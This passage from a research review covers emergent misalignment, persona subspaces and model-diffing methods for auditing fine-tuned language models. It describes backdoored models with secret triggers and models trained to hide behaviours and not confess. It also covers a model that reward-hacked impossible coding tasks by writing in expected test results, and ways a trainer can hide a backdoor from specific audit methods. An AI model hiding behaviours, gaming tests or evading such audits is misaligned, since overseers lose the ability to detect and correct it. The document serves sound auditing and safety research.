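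Penalising a direction in the activations during training may not be enough either. Nadaf notes that when Chen and colleagues tried this with a persona vector, the model ended up using other directions for the same trait. Nadaf's method removed the whole subspace instead of penalising its use, which may explain the different outcome.

Activations give the clearest evidence so far of where persona training acts, but they show where the trait appears, and the weight changes that produce it can be elsewhere. Someone who compares only the weights could easily miss the persona.

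### Limits of the blocking result

Blocking the persona subspace stopped the model from learning even the narrow behaviour in its training data, and the score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Perhaps giving reckless advice in one domain is already part of the broader persona. But the block may also have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, which Nadaf did not test. A harmless fine-tuning run kept its full score under the same block, but that doesn't settle the matter, because both scores come from a judge's ratings of alignment, which the block raises anyway. In Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiment, the narrow behaviour did survive, so it can be separated from the broader persona.

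All of Nadaf's experiments used one 14-billion-parameter model and LoRA. The model had already been post-trained, so the subspace existed before the bad fine-tuning but may not have existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues' results on base models make it plausible that the subspace originated in pretraining, though they studied other models and a different set of directions.

### Shared attention heads

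In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components that carry the trait. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and estimated a misalignment direction for each copy. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the original's activations shifted along that direction.

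Of 368 candidate heads, three were among the top five in all three models. Three random sets of five would almost never have even one head in common. These heads are near the middle of the network, where Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found that steering towards an unsafe persona worked best.

When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sport. When they replaced random heads in the same layers instead, misalignment averaged 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. Answers did not become less coherent. For the three shared heads, outputs from one misaligned model could also partly replace those of another.

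This result supports the idea that training on different kinds of bad behavior relies on the same internal mechanisms, although the final tests used only nine prompts. Like other patching results, it does not show which weight changes are responsible.

### Doubts about the persona account

Haseeb and Tahir's three misaligned models all learned from bad advice, and the three in which Nadaf found almost the same shift in activations learned from advice in the same fields. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that the similarity may depend on this shared type of training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5%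 to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment depends on how close a question is to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each question's activation and the average activation of the training prompts. The closer the question, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Zhang and colleagues similarly used activations from before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

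Models prompted to be evil did not generally show this pattern, and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. Olmo was an exception, with correlations of −0.66 for the evil prompt and −0.65 for fine-tuning. The distance effect also does not rule out the use of persona traits, because fine-tuning could strengthen an existing trait mainly on questions that resemble the training data.

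Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that bad fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters. They had four large models each play 100 characters while answering a questionnaire about moral values, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. In-character answers to repeated questions also became less consistent.

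The misaligned models mostly still rated care and fairness highly, while the original models gave both low ratings when playing toxic characters. This suggests that the misaligned models had not simply adopted a toxic character.

To look for damage inside the model, Costa and Vicente gave versions of Qwen3-235B prompts for 1,000 characters and measured how many directions their activations effectively varied along:

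participation ratio = (Σ<sub>*i*</sub> λ<sub>*i*</sub>)² / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> λ<sub>*i*</sub>²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Four equally strong directions give a ratio of 4, and one dominant direction gives a ratio near 1. Moving all the characters the same distance towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged. In the last layer of the model trained on insecure code, the ratio was 10.5% lower than the original model's. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after training on secure code.

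The extra drop averaged only about half a percentage point across all layers, and each condition had one training run. Training on secure code also caused much of the behavioural damage, reducing the consistency of answers by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code. The evidence for collapse is therefore weaker than the evidence that steering or blocking persona directions changes behaviour. Costa and Vicente say that a model could shift towards bad traits and lose some detail in its characters at the same time, which seems likely enough.

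### Deliberately trained good characters

Good traits also spread beyond their training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points.

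In a stricter experiment, where all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including one that measured cheating on impossible coding tasks. This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on many alignment tests, a model's scores on different tests were only weakly related. If they all reflected a single good character, they would probably be more strongly related.

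In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow one of four ethical outlooks, such as consequentialism or virtue ethics. Half of the 1,000 training examples were ordinary helpful answers, and the other half concerned one kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. The trained models were safer across a broad range of harms and tended to endorse statements that matched their outlook. They could have become safer by learning to refuse one kind of request, without any change of character, but that would not explain why a model trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist beliefs. However, the training answers may have expressed some of those beliefs.

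*Character training* can also transfer unevenly. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training models to be cautious with money also made Gemma models cautious with computing time, but affected their decisions about saving lives less. The training's success depended strongly on the model family. It also increased the models' preference for short-term rewards.

These results concern behaviour, so they can't show whether training strengthened traits that the models already represented. The internal evidence for good characters comes mainly from steering. Lu and colleagues found helpful human roles in base models. In a misaligned Llama model, Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for claims about being an assistant, which lowered the model's misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. To test whether training a good character depends on such traits, researchers could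 extract a subspace for honesty before training, then block it while rewarding honest answers about health. They could then check whether the model still became more honest about other subjects.

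## Comparisons of different behaviours trained into the same model

Most of the differences described so far come from experiments that also differed in starting model, training method or amount of data. No published experiment appears to have trained safety, a persona and a capability into separate copies of one model using the same training setup. The few narrower comparisons that exist give little support to the idea that safety training is a special case.

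### Four tasks in one small model

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra) is the nearest thing to a direct test of safety against capability. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, one to refuse harmful requests from WildJailbreak, one to solve GSM8K problems, one to judge how a sentence bears on another, and one to call software tools. All four runs used SFT on all the weights, with the same optimizer and learning rate. The first three copies had 2,000 training examples each, but the tool-calling copy had only 50.

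Chopra compared the activations before and after training, first directly and then split into features by a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the average cosine similarity at the end of training, where 1 means no change in direction.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
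| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Tool calling (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations barely moved, while the features near the output changed a lot. The two measures can disagree because a vector's largest components dominate its cosine similarity, and these may be nearly the same for every text. The autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold, so a small movement can switch features on or off. Some of the change in features may also occur only because an autoencoder built for the original model fits the fine-tuned one less well.

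Safety is not an outlier in this table. At layer 22, the features for safety changed almost exactly as much as those for mathematics. The raw activations for safety changed slightly less, perhaps because the model could already refuse before this training.

Chopra nevertheless concludes that safety training is different, based on the earlier feature counts (30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22). But those counts don't include every feature that changed. The method finds the main directions in which the activations moved, flags those that switch unusually many features, and lists ten features for each flagged direction. The counts therefore reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

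Even the three directions flagged for refusal at layer 7 may be a product of the flagging rule. Chopra kept just enough directions to explain 90% of the variance, then flagged any that switched features at a rate more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or the top five if none did. The first direction alone explained 89.3% of the variance, so the analysis probably kept very few others, but three directions can all exceed the threshold only if at least ten are kept. The most likely explanation is that only three were kept, none exceeded the threshold, and the fallback flagged them all. If so, the change at layer 7 was unusually concentrated in one direction, which is different from finding that safety training acts earlier in the network.

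Judging by their descriptions, only two of the 30 features at layer 7 concerned safety, and none of the ten at layer 22 did. After the mathematics training, the largest group of features at layer 22 concerned computer code.

### Safety against one other kind of training

Ponkshe and colleagues found that their safety updates overlapped most with mathematics training. They also measured how much of each later update's squared norm lay along the main directions of the alignment update. The share was similar for training on mathematics and on harmful answers, and about the same as for random directions, so neither kind of training concentrated its changes along the alignment directions. They did not train a persona.

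Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, kept the training setup more constant, varying only the preference data. Paul trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 3B with DPO, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers so that the model learned to be either more harmful or less helpful. After the same number of steps, the two kinds of adapter had updates of about the same size, but the updates differed in their directions and in how evenly they were spread over those directions. The strongest pattern of variation among the updates separated the two objectives perfectly and was almost unrelated to training length.

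This is good evidence that the training data changes the weights in a recognisable way even when the method stays the same. It isn't evidence that safety training makes a smaller change, because the sizes matched. Paul used only one dataset for each objective and one random seed for all the DPO runs. Two helpfulness datasets on different topics might produce weight changes that are just as easy to tell apart, in which case the differences would come from the dataset rather than the kind of behaviour.

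A model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied three instruction-tuned models and versions of them trained further to decline both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also identified unanswerable questions with 81–86% accuracy. A classifier trained to identify unanswerable questions was only 58–63% accurate on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. Much of what researchers call a safety direction may therefore be a direction for declining in general, which training in honesty could also change.

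An adapter's rank doesn't clearly separate safety, persona and capability training. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-one adapter recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-32B. Rank-one adapters can also make a model give bad medical advice.

### Repairing a model with its own attention heads

An exploratory experiment posted online in August 2026 used a medical adapter that had reduced Qwen2.5-7B's safe answers from 30 to 3 out of 36. The experimenter copied the outputs of 17 attention heads, all in layers 12–19, from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which raised the number of safe answers to 27. The heads and MLP slices that the adapter had changed most were not the ones that most affected behaviour (rank correlation −0.17).

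The same experimenter also looked for the components behind sycophancy. The chat model was already sycophantic, so this experiment needed no adapter, and the experimenter switched components off instead of copying them. Switching off nine heads in layers 10–16 and three groups of MLP neurons lowered the rate of sycophantic choices from 97% to 78%. The two sets of heads come from neighbouring layers, but the interventions and tests were too different to show which behaviour is easier to remove. The experimenter used one random seed and small samples, and asked readers to treat the numbers as worked examples, not measurements.

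### Internal change and output change

Whether a change looks thin can also depend on whether researchers measure activations or output. In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell fine-tuned Llama models on four kinds of text, using the same LoRA settings and 50 training steps for each. In the 70-billion-parameter model, advertising copy caused the largest internal change by a crosscoder-based measure, but the smallest change in output, with a KL divergence of 0.48. General instruction data caused the smallest internal change but a larger change in output, with a KL divergence of 1.41.

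The rank correlation between internal and output change was −0.80, but with only four points, a correlation at least that negative would occur by chance about one time in six. In the late layers, the instruction data ranked highest on a second measure of internal change but lowest on the crosscoder measure. The experiment is therefore not strong evidence that internal and output change generally move in opposite directions.

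### What else can make two behaviours look different

Even when researchers start from one model, at least six other things can produce a difference between behaviours.

The training method and its settings affect how many tokens fine-tuning shifts. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) supports the earlier finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics shifts fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning does. *Sparse but Critical* includes two reinforcement learning runs on the same dataset, and the run with a tighter limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability left more positions nearly unchanged.

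Behaviours are also often trained with different numbers of examples and steps. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), adding more refusal examples moved a model's mathematics answers further from the original model's and made them less accurate. In Chopra's mathematics run, the similarity of the layer-22 features fell from 0.793 after 400 examples to 0.708 after 2,000. The tool-calling run stopped at 50 examples, so its high similarity is weak evidence about tool calling.

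LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model differently even when the training data is the same. In one reinforcement learning comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning and left the embedding and output layers unchanged. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. After low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full SFT, which moved the activations in the opposite direction along the persona direction. The full SFT run also used twice the learning rate, which may partly explain the difference.

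With bad medical advice, though, Drake and Eberstadt found a misalignment rate of over 20% after full SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues, who also used openly bad advice, found that LoRA hardly affected how far an unsafe persona spread. The effect of LoRA therefore seems to depend on what the model is learning, so a comparison of two behaviours under LoRA alone might not hold for full fine-tuning.

The order in which a model learns two behaviours can change the result. When Son and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests first and unanswerable questions second, its general abilities suffered substantially, but they survived when the order was reversed. The data used at the end of pretraining can also matter. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), the same mathematics training cut refusals by 18.2 percentage points in a model whose pretraining ended with web text, but by 10.5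 points in one whose pretraining ended with safety data.

The evaluation text is another confound. Chopra measured each copy on text from its own task, with harmful requests for the refusal copy and arithmetic for the mathematics copy. These texts activate different features even before fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning also vary widely with the choice of safety test.

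Finally, one model may have learned its behaviour less well than another. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 models that were supposed to have a hidden behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven passed. A small weight change in one of the other six might mean only that training had mostly failed.

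### A matched test

A fair test of whether the kind of behaviour matters could run as follows:

1. Choose one model that follows instructions but rarely refuses, so that safety training has as much left to teach as the other two kinds.
2. Prepare three equally large datasets that teach refusal, a consistent character and mathematics. Add a fourth of ordinary helpful answers as a benign control.
3. Train copies on each dataset with one recipe, using at least five random seeds, and save checkpoints along the way.
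4. Pick checkpoints at which the three behaviours are about equally strong.
5. Compare weights, activations and next-token probabilities, using the same texts for every copy.

The answers should be similar in length, in variety and in how likely the starting model finds them. Variety matters because of its effect on rank. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that refusals with more varied openings raise the stable rank of the update, which is a way of counting directions that gives little weight to faint ones:

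stable rank = ‖Δ*W*‖<sub>F</sub>² / ‖Δ*W*‖<sub>2</sub>²

Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. Ten equally strong directions give a stable rank of 10, while one strong direction and nine that are a tenth as strong give 1.09. If every refusal in the training data began with "I'm sorry", safety fine-tuning could look low-rank only because the dataset was repetitive.

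The benign control shows how much change any fine-tuning would cause. In one of the models that Costa and Vicente tested, training on insecure code lowered a measure of how consistently the model played its characters from 4.08 to 2.66. Training on secure code lowered it to 2.63, so the drop was not specific to insecure code, and they left the model out of their main analysis. Another option is to train each behaviour and its opposite, then subtract one weight change from the other, as in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. This should mostly cancel out whatever the two runs have in common.

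Equal strength is the hardest condition to meet, because refusing 70% of harmful requests and solving 70% of mathematics problems are not the same amount of learning. One compromise is to compare the checkpoints at which each training recipe has achieved half of its final improvement. Another is to plot the size of the internal change against the strength of each behaviour over the whole run, much as Mukherjee and colleagues did for rates inside and outside the training domain. If one curve stayed below the others throughout, the choice of a matching point would matter less.

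Comparisons need several seeds because two runs on identical data can produce quite different updates, as the mathematics experiments of Nikolich and colleagues showed. The differences between behaviours should be clearly larger than those between seeds. A second dataset for each behaviour would address the weakness in Paul's experiment.

Comparisons of activations and output tokens should use shared texts that include neutral passages and examples of all three tasks. Son and colleagues provide a good example for the refusal prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four questions. The questions in each set have the same topic and format, but small edits determine whether the model should answer. For instance, a question about finding someone's phone number can name a real private person or someone who doesn't exist.

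The whole experiment should then be repeated with a second training method. This would require a lot of training, but *AuditBench* (2026) has already trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into one base model in several ways, producing 56 models. If refusal needed the smallest change under both methods, the content of the behaviour would be the likely reason. If the order of the three behaviours reversed between methods, the claim that "safety training is thin" would apply only to a particular training method.

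## What the differences tell an auditor

In a matched test, the researcher knows what each copy of the model had to learn. An auditor usually has the model from before and after fine-tuning but not the training data, and has to find out what the model learned. The training may have had an unintended side effect, or somebody may have planted a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, so ordinary questions will almost never reveal it.

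An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can check which oddities it already had. If a fine-tuned model adds chocolate to every recipe and the earlier model did too, the fine-tuning isn't the cause. Without the earlier model, the auditor has to guess what is normal. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for backdoors in the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. When they analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, the method still worked perfectly on some models but did little better than chance on others.

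Even with both the base and fine-tuned models, an auditor can't always tell what the trainer intended. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) traces censorship of certain topics to a released model's post-training, but notes that a comparison with the base model can't show whether the developer installed it on purpose. The censorship signal was also much weaker than those from planted backdoors.

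### The Activation Difference Lens

A narrow fine-tune, meaning one on a single topic or task, often affects how a model processes text that has nothing to do with that topic. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to build the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and save the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens.
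2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the passages.
3. Translate each average difference into words. One way is to pass it straight to the model's output layer. Another, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that only repeats words, so that the model tends to name whatever the vector represents.
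4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent.

For a model that had learned false baking advice, step 3 produced words such as "culinary". In step 4, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a text about a method for baking cakes.

The tests covered 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had been trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. Another six had been trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

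To test whether ADL would help an auditor, the researchers gave its results to a language model agent that could also ask both models a limited number of questions. Another language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. Roughly, a grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad subject of the training, and a 4 required specific details.

| Agent | Tools | Questions allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
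|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 chat (weaker) | ADL | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 chat (weaker) | Prompting only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The paper's headline claim, that ADL makes an agent over 30 times better at finding details, comes from comparing 30% with 1%. Small changes in the 1% would change that ratio a lot, and the ratio was only 10 for the weaker agent. The rise from 39% to 91% in finding the broad subject is stronger evidence, especially since the agent without ADL could ask ten times as many questions.

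Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its training error by representing cake all the time. To test this, they found the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then reset the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction to the original model's values. All three models they tested then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

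The trace of the narrow fine-tune was still readable in the difference between the fine-tuned chat model and the base model, even though that difference also included all the chat training. A late, narrow fine-tune can evidently obscure the much broader training before it.

### Why broader training is harder to read

The same paper gives good reasons not to expect this success on production models. When the researchers used ADL to compare three base models with their ordinary chat versions, they found no clear trace of chat training. They could have missed something, because they didn't have the real training data and used a public chat dataset instead. But other tools do detect changes from chat training, such as the refusal features that crosscoders found in Gemma 2 2B.

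One likely reason is that ADL averages over ordinary text. Suppose training adds a vector of length 10 to the activations, but only on harmful requests, which make up one passage in 1,000. The average difference has a length of only 0.01. A constant shift of length 1 on every passage would produce an average difference 100 times as large, even though the shift may matter much less.

Mixing other text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace. Minder, Slocum and colleagues trained small models on 40,000 false-fact documents plus varying amounts of pretraining text. Adding one pretraining document for every ten false ones reduced the trace considerably. When the two kinds were mixed equally, no agent reached an average grade of 2. The models, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

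That explanation doesn't work for emergent misalignment. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the bad advice, the trace became weaker, though it was still more informative than 50 questions without ADL. The models stayed about as misaligned as before, so a weaker trace doesn't necessarily mean weaker behaviour.

Production post-training, such as Olmo 3 Think's, is much more like these mixed runs than like a narrow fine-tune. A harmful behaviour that came from a small part of such a mixture might leave no constant signal.

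Some of what ADL misses may still be visible in the output probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it compares the models' raw scores (logits) for every possible next token and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. It then counts how often each token makes the list. This method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every tested ratio of pretraining text to fine-tuning text, including two to one.

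Kocher and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models score highly and was then trained to hide them. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and related to at least a third of the beliefs. They depended on the choice of text, and Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish. But the researchers already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would still have to discover the belief that reward models give recipes higher scores for including it.

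### Features, weights and self-description

Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow fine-tuning because their training objective rewards reconstructing frequent features that both models share more than reconstructing rare changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second objective: reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. Only features outside a reserved shared group can contribute to this second reconstruction. The training text includes answers written by each model, which makes the differences easier to detect.

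Kassem and colleagues tested the three features that looked most specific to each fine-tuned model, by steering with them and by reading the texts that activated them most. They found a feature connected with the trained behaviour in all ten models, compared with six using the next-best crosscoder. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data where available. An auditor might not have that data, but leaving it out didn't change the results much.

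In the organisms with emergent misalignment, the method found two separate features, one that increased harmful advice and one that controlled refusal. Strengthening the harmful-advice feature in the original model also produced misaligned answers, which supports the idea that the fine-tuning made an existing trait more active.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no distinctive features. This is a weak check because identical models have no differences to misread. Comparing the original model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would have been a harder test.

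Zhong and Raghunathan use the weights instead. They take the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, for the two matrices in each layer that write to the activations. They apply singular value decomposition to these differences and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix. While the model is in use, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. A text triggers an alert if it produces a similarity outside the range seen so far.

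False alarms become rarer with use. If the texts arrive in random order, the chance that the latest of *n* texts sets a new high or low for one direction is at most 2/*n*. For *t* directions, this gives:

false alarm rate ≲ 2*t*/*n*

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions, so the limit falls to 1% after 256,000 texts. The real rate can be lower because one unusual text may set records in many directions at once.

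In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, the monitor caught at least 93% of the answers to prompts with a trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth it caught only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in normal conversations. But a monitor of this kind can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't reveal one before release unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

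A model can also learn to describe its own weight difference. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small fine-tunes of one model, each trained to write about a particular topic only after a secret code. They then trained one LoRA adapter on most of these fine-tunes to make a fine-tuned model name its topic. On 100 held-out fine-tunes, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

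The skill was narrow, and an adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarising news that a model had learned. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret codes instead, it got none of the 100 right. They suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behaviour by producing some of it, but can name the trigger only by working backwards from the part of the model that recognises it.

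In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the idea work more broadly with a 70-billion-parameter model and several hundred fine-tunes of many kinds. They tested it on nine models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter revealed the loss of refusals at least once in seven of them, but never the cipher. In the model with 52 false beliefs, it revealed 16 learned biases but not the underlying aim of pleasing reward models.

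The adapter was also better at reporting new behaviours than old ones. It described two test behaviours in 22–26% of answers when they came from later fine-tuning, but in only 8–10% when the model it was trained on already had them.

### False alarms and evasion

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. It scored each method by how high it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. The best method translated the weight difference into words using an estimate of how the later layers would transform it, and ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, so these scores are useful for comparing methods but don't measure how often an auditor would detect a backdoor.

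For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. For example, one method ranked the trigger highly for both the backdoored model and its control, because any model trained on those prompts learns to recognise the trigger. Without a control, an auditor could mistake that high ranking for evidence of a backdoor.

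Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a trainer who anticipates an audit can hide a backdoor from some methods. Training that discourages any trace on ordinary text defeated ADL and Diff Mining but barely affected the best weight method. Other changes to the training or the weights hid the backdoor from the weight methods but not from ADL or Diff Mining, so no single method withstood both approaches.

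### Benchmarks and released models

The models in *AuditBench* are harder to audit than most of these organisms, because further training taught them not to admit their hidden behaviours. An agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

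Interpretability tools did less well. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and then trained with SFT not to confess. On models trained with KTO not to confess, they made the agent slightly worse on average. These tools used only the fine-tuned model, so the results don't show how much comparing it with the earlier model would help.

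The training method strongly affected how hard a model was to audit. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, trained with documents and SFT, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, trained with example conversations and KTO. Both groups had the same 14 hidden behaviours, so the behaviours can't explain the difference.

Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its program. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

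Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their introspection adapter on this benchmark and 53% for the next-best tool. But *AuditBench* itself reports 58.0% for the best prompting tool, so the adapter's advantage over that tool may be much smaller than six points.

Audits of released models are harder to check because nobody has a list of right answers. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had another model summarise the conversations that were most extreme along each weight direction. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one or two of the other models' directions. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

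In Llama, 67 of the summaries mentioned refusal and 64 mentioned mathematics or formulas. Keyword counts are crude, but these give no sign that safety training left a weaker trace than mathematics training. The counts also didn't simply follow the training data. Political content made up about 2–4% of the OLMo examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, yet none of OLMo's directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data may be present without changing behaviour much, so an auditor who has the training data still needs to test the model.

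At least one developer seems to have used model diffing in a release audit. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on logit diff amplification in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. This technique exaggerates the change between two models while generating text, so that rare new behaviours appear more often:

amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score)

Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful opening from 0.001% to 0.1%. An auditor would need about 1,000 samples to see it once. Amplifying the change with α = 1 would raise the probability to about 9%, so a dozen samples would probably be enough. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, which limits how rare a behaviour the auditor can find this way.

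### Matching the audit to the change

An auditor who compares only the first few tokens of answers has a good chance of noticing that a model no longer refuses. The same check could miss a change in reasoning, because the important tokens are scattered through the solution. It could also miss a persona that emerges only in a long conversation.

An auditor who looks only for large weight changes will mostly find those from SFT, which may be harmless, and can miss the much smaller updates from reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan monitor the directions of an update regardless of its overall size, which may be why their method also worked on models poisoned during reinforcement learning.

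An auditor can check known directions quickly, and they suit persona changes because the traits often exist before fine-tuning. But a monitor for one kind of misalignment may not detect another, since their directions can be almost perpendicular, as in Olmo 3.1. A newly learned fact may not lie along any direction the auditor has thought to measure. For such facts, comparing outputs on several kinds of text is probably a better start.

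An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by training the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* measures how fast a model learns the behaviour when only a small fraction of its parameters can change. The result is reliable only if that fraction is well chosen, and the auditor needs examples of the behaviour to train on.

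An auditor can't tell from the size of a difference alone whether it is harmful, whichever measure they use. Mixing in ordinary conversations made emergent misalignment harder to read without removing it, and a backdoor may cause no visible difference until someone uses the trigger. The most useful comparison is therefore with a control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. A developer can train one fairly easily, but an outside auditor without the original prompts can only approximate it.

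## How well each kind of training survives further fine-tuning

An audit describes one version of a model, and anyone who has the weights can train another. Often they have a harmless aim, such as teaching the model chemistry or a company's writing style, and want its refusals, character and mathematical skill to survive. People who claim that safety training makes only a thin change to a model usually predict that further fine-tuning will easily undo it.

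### Why thin need not mean fragile

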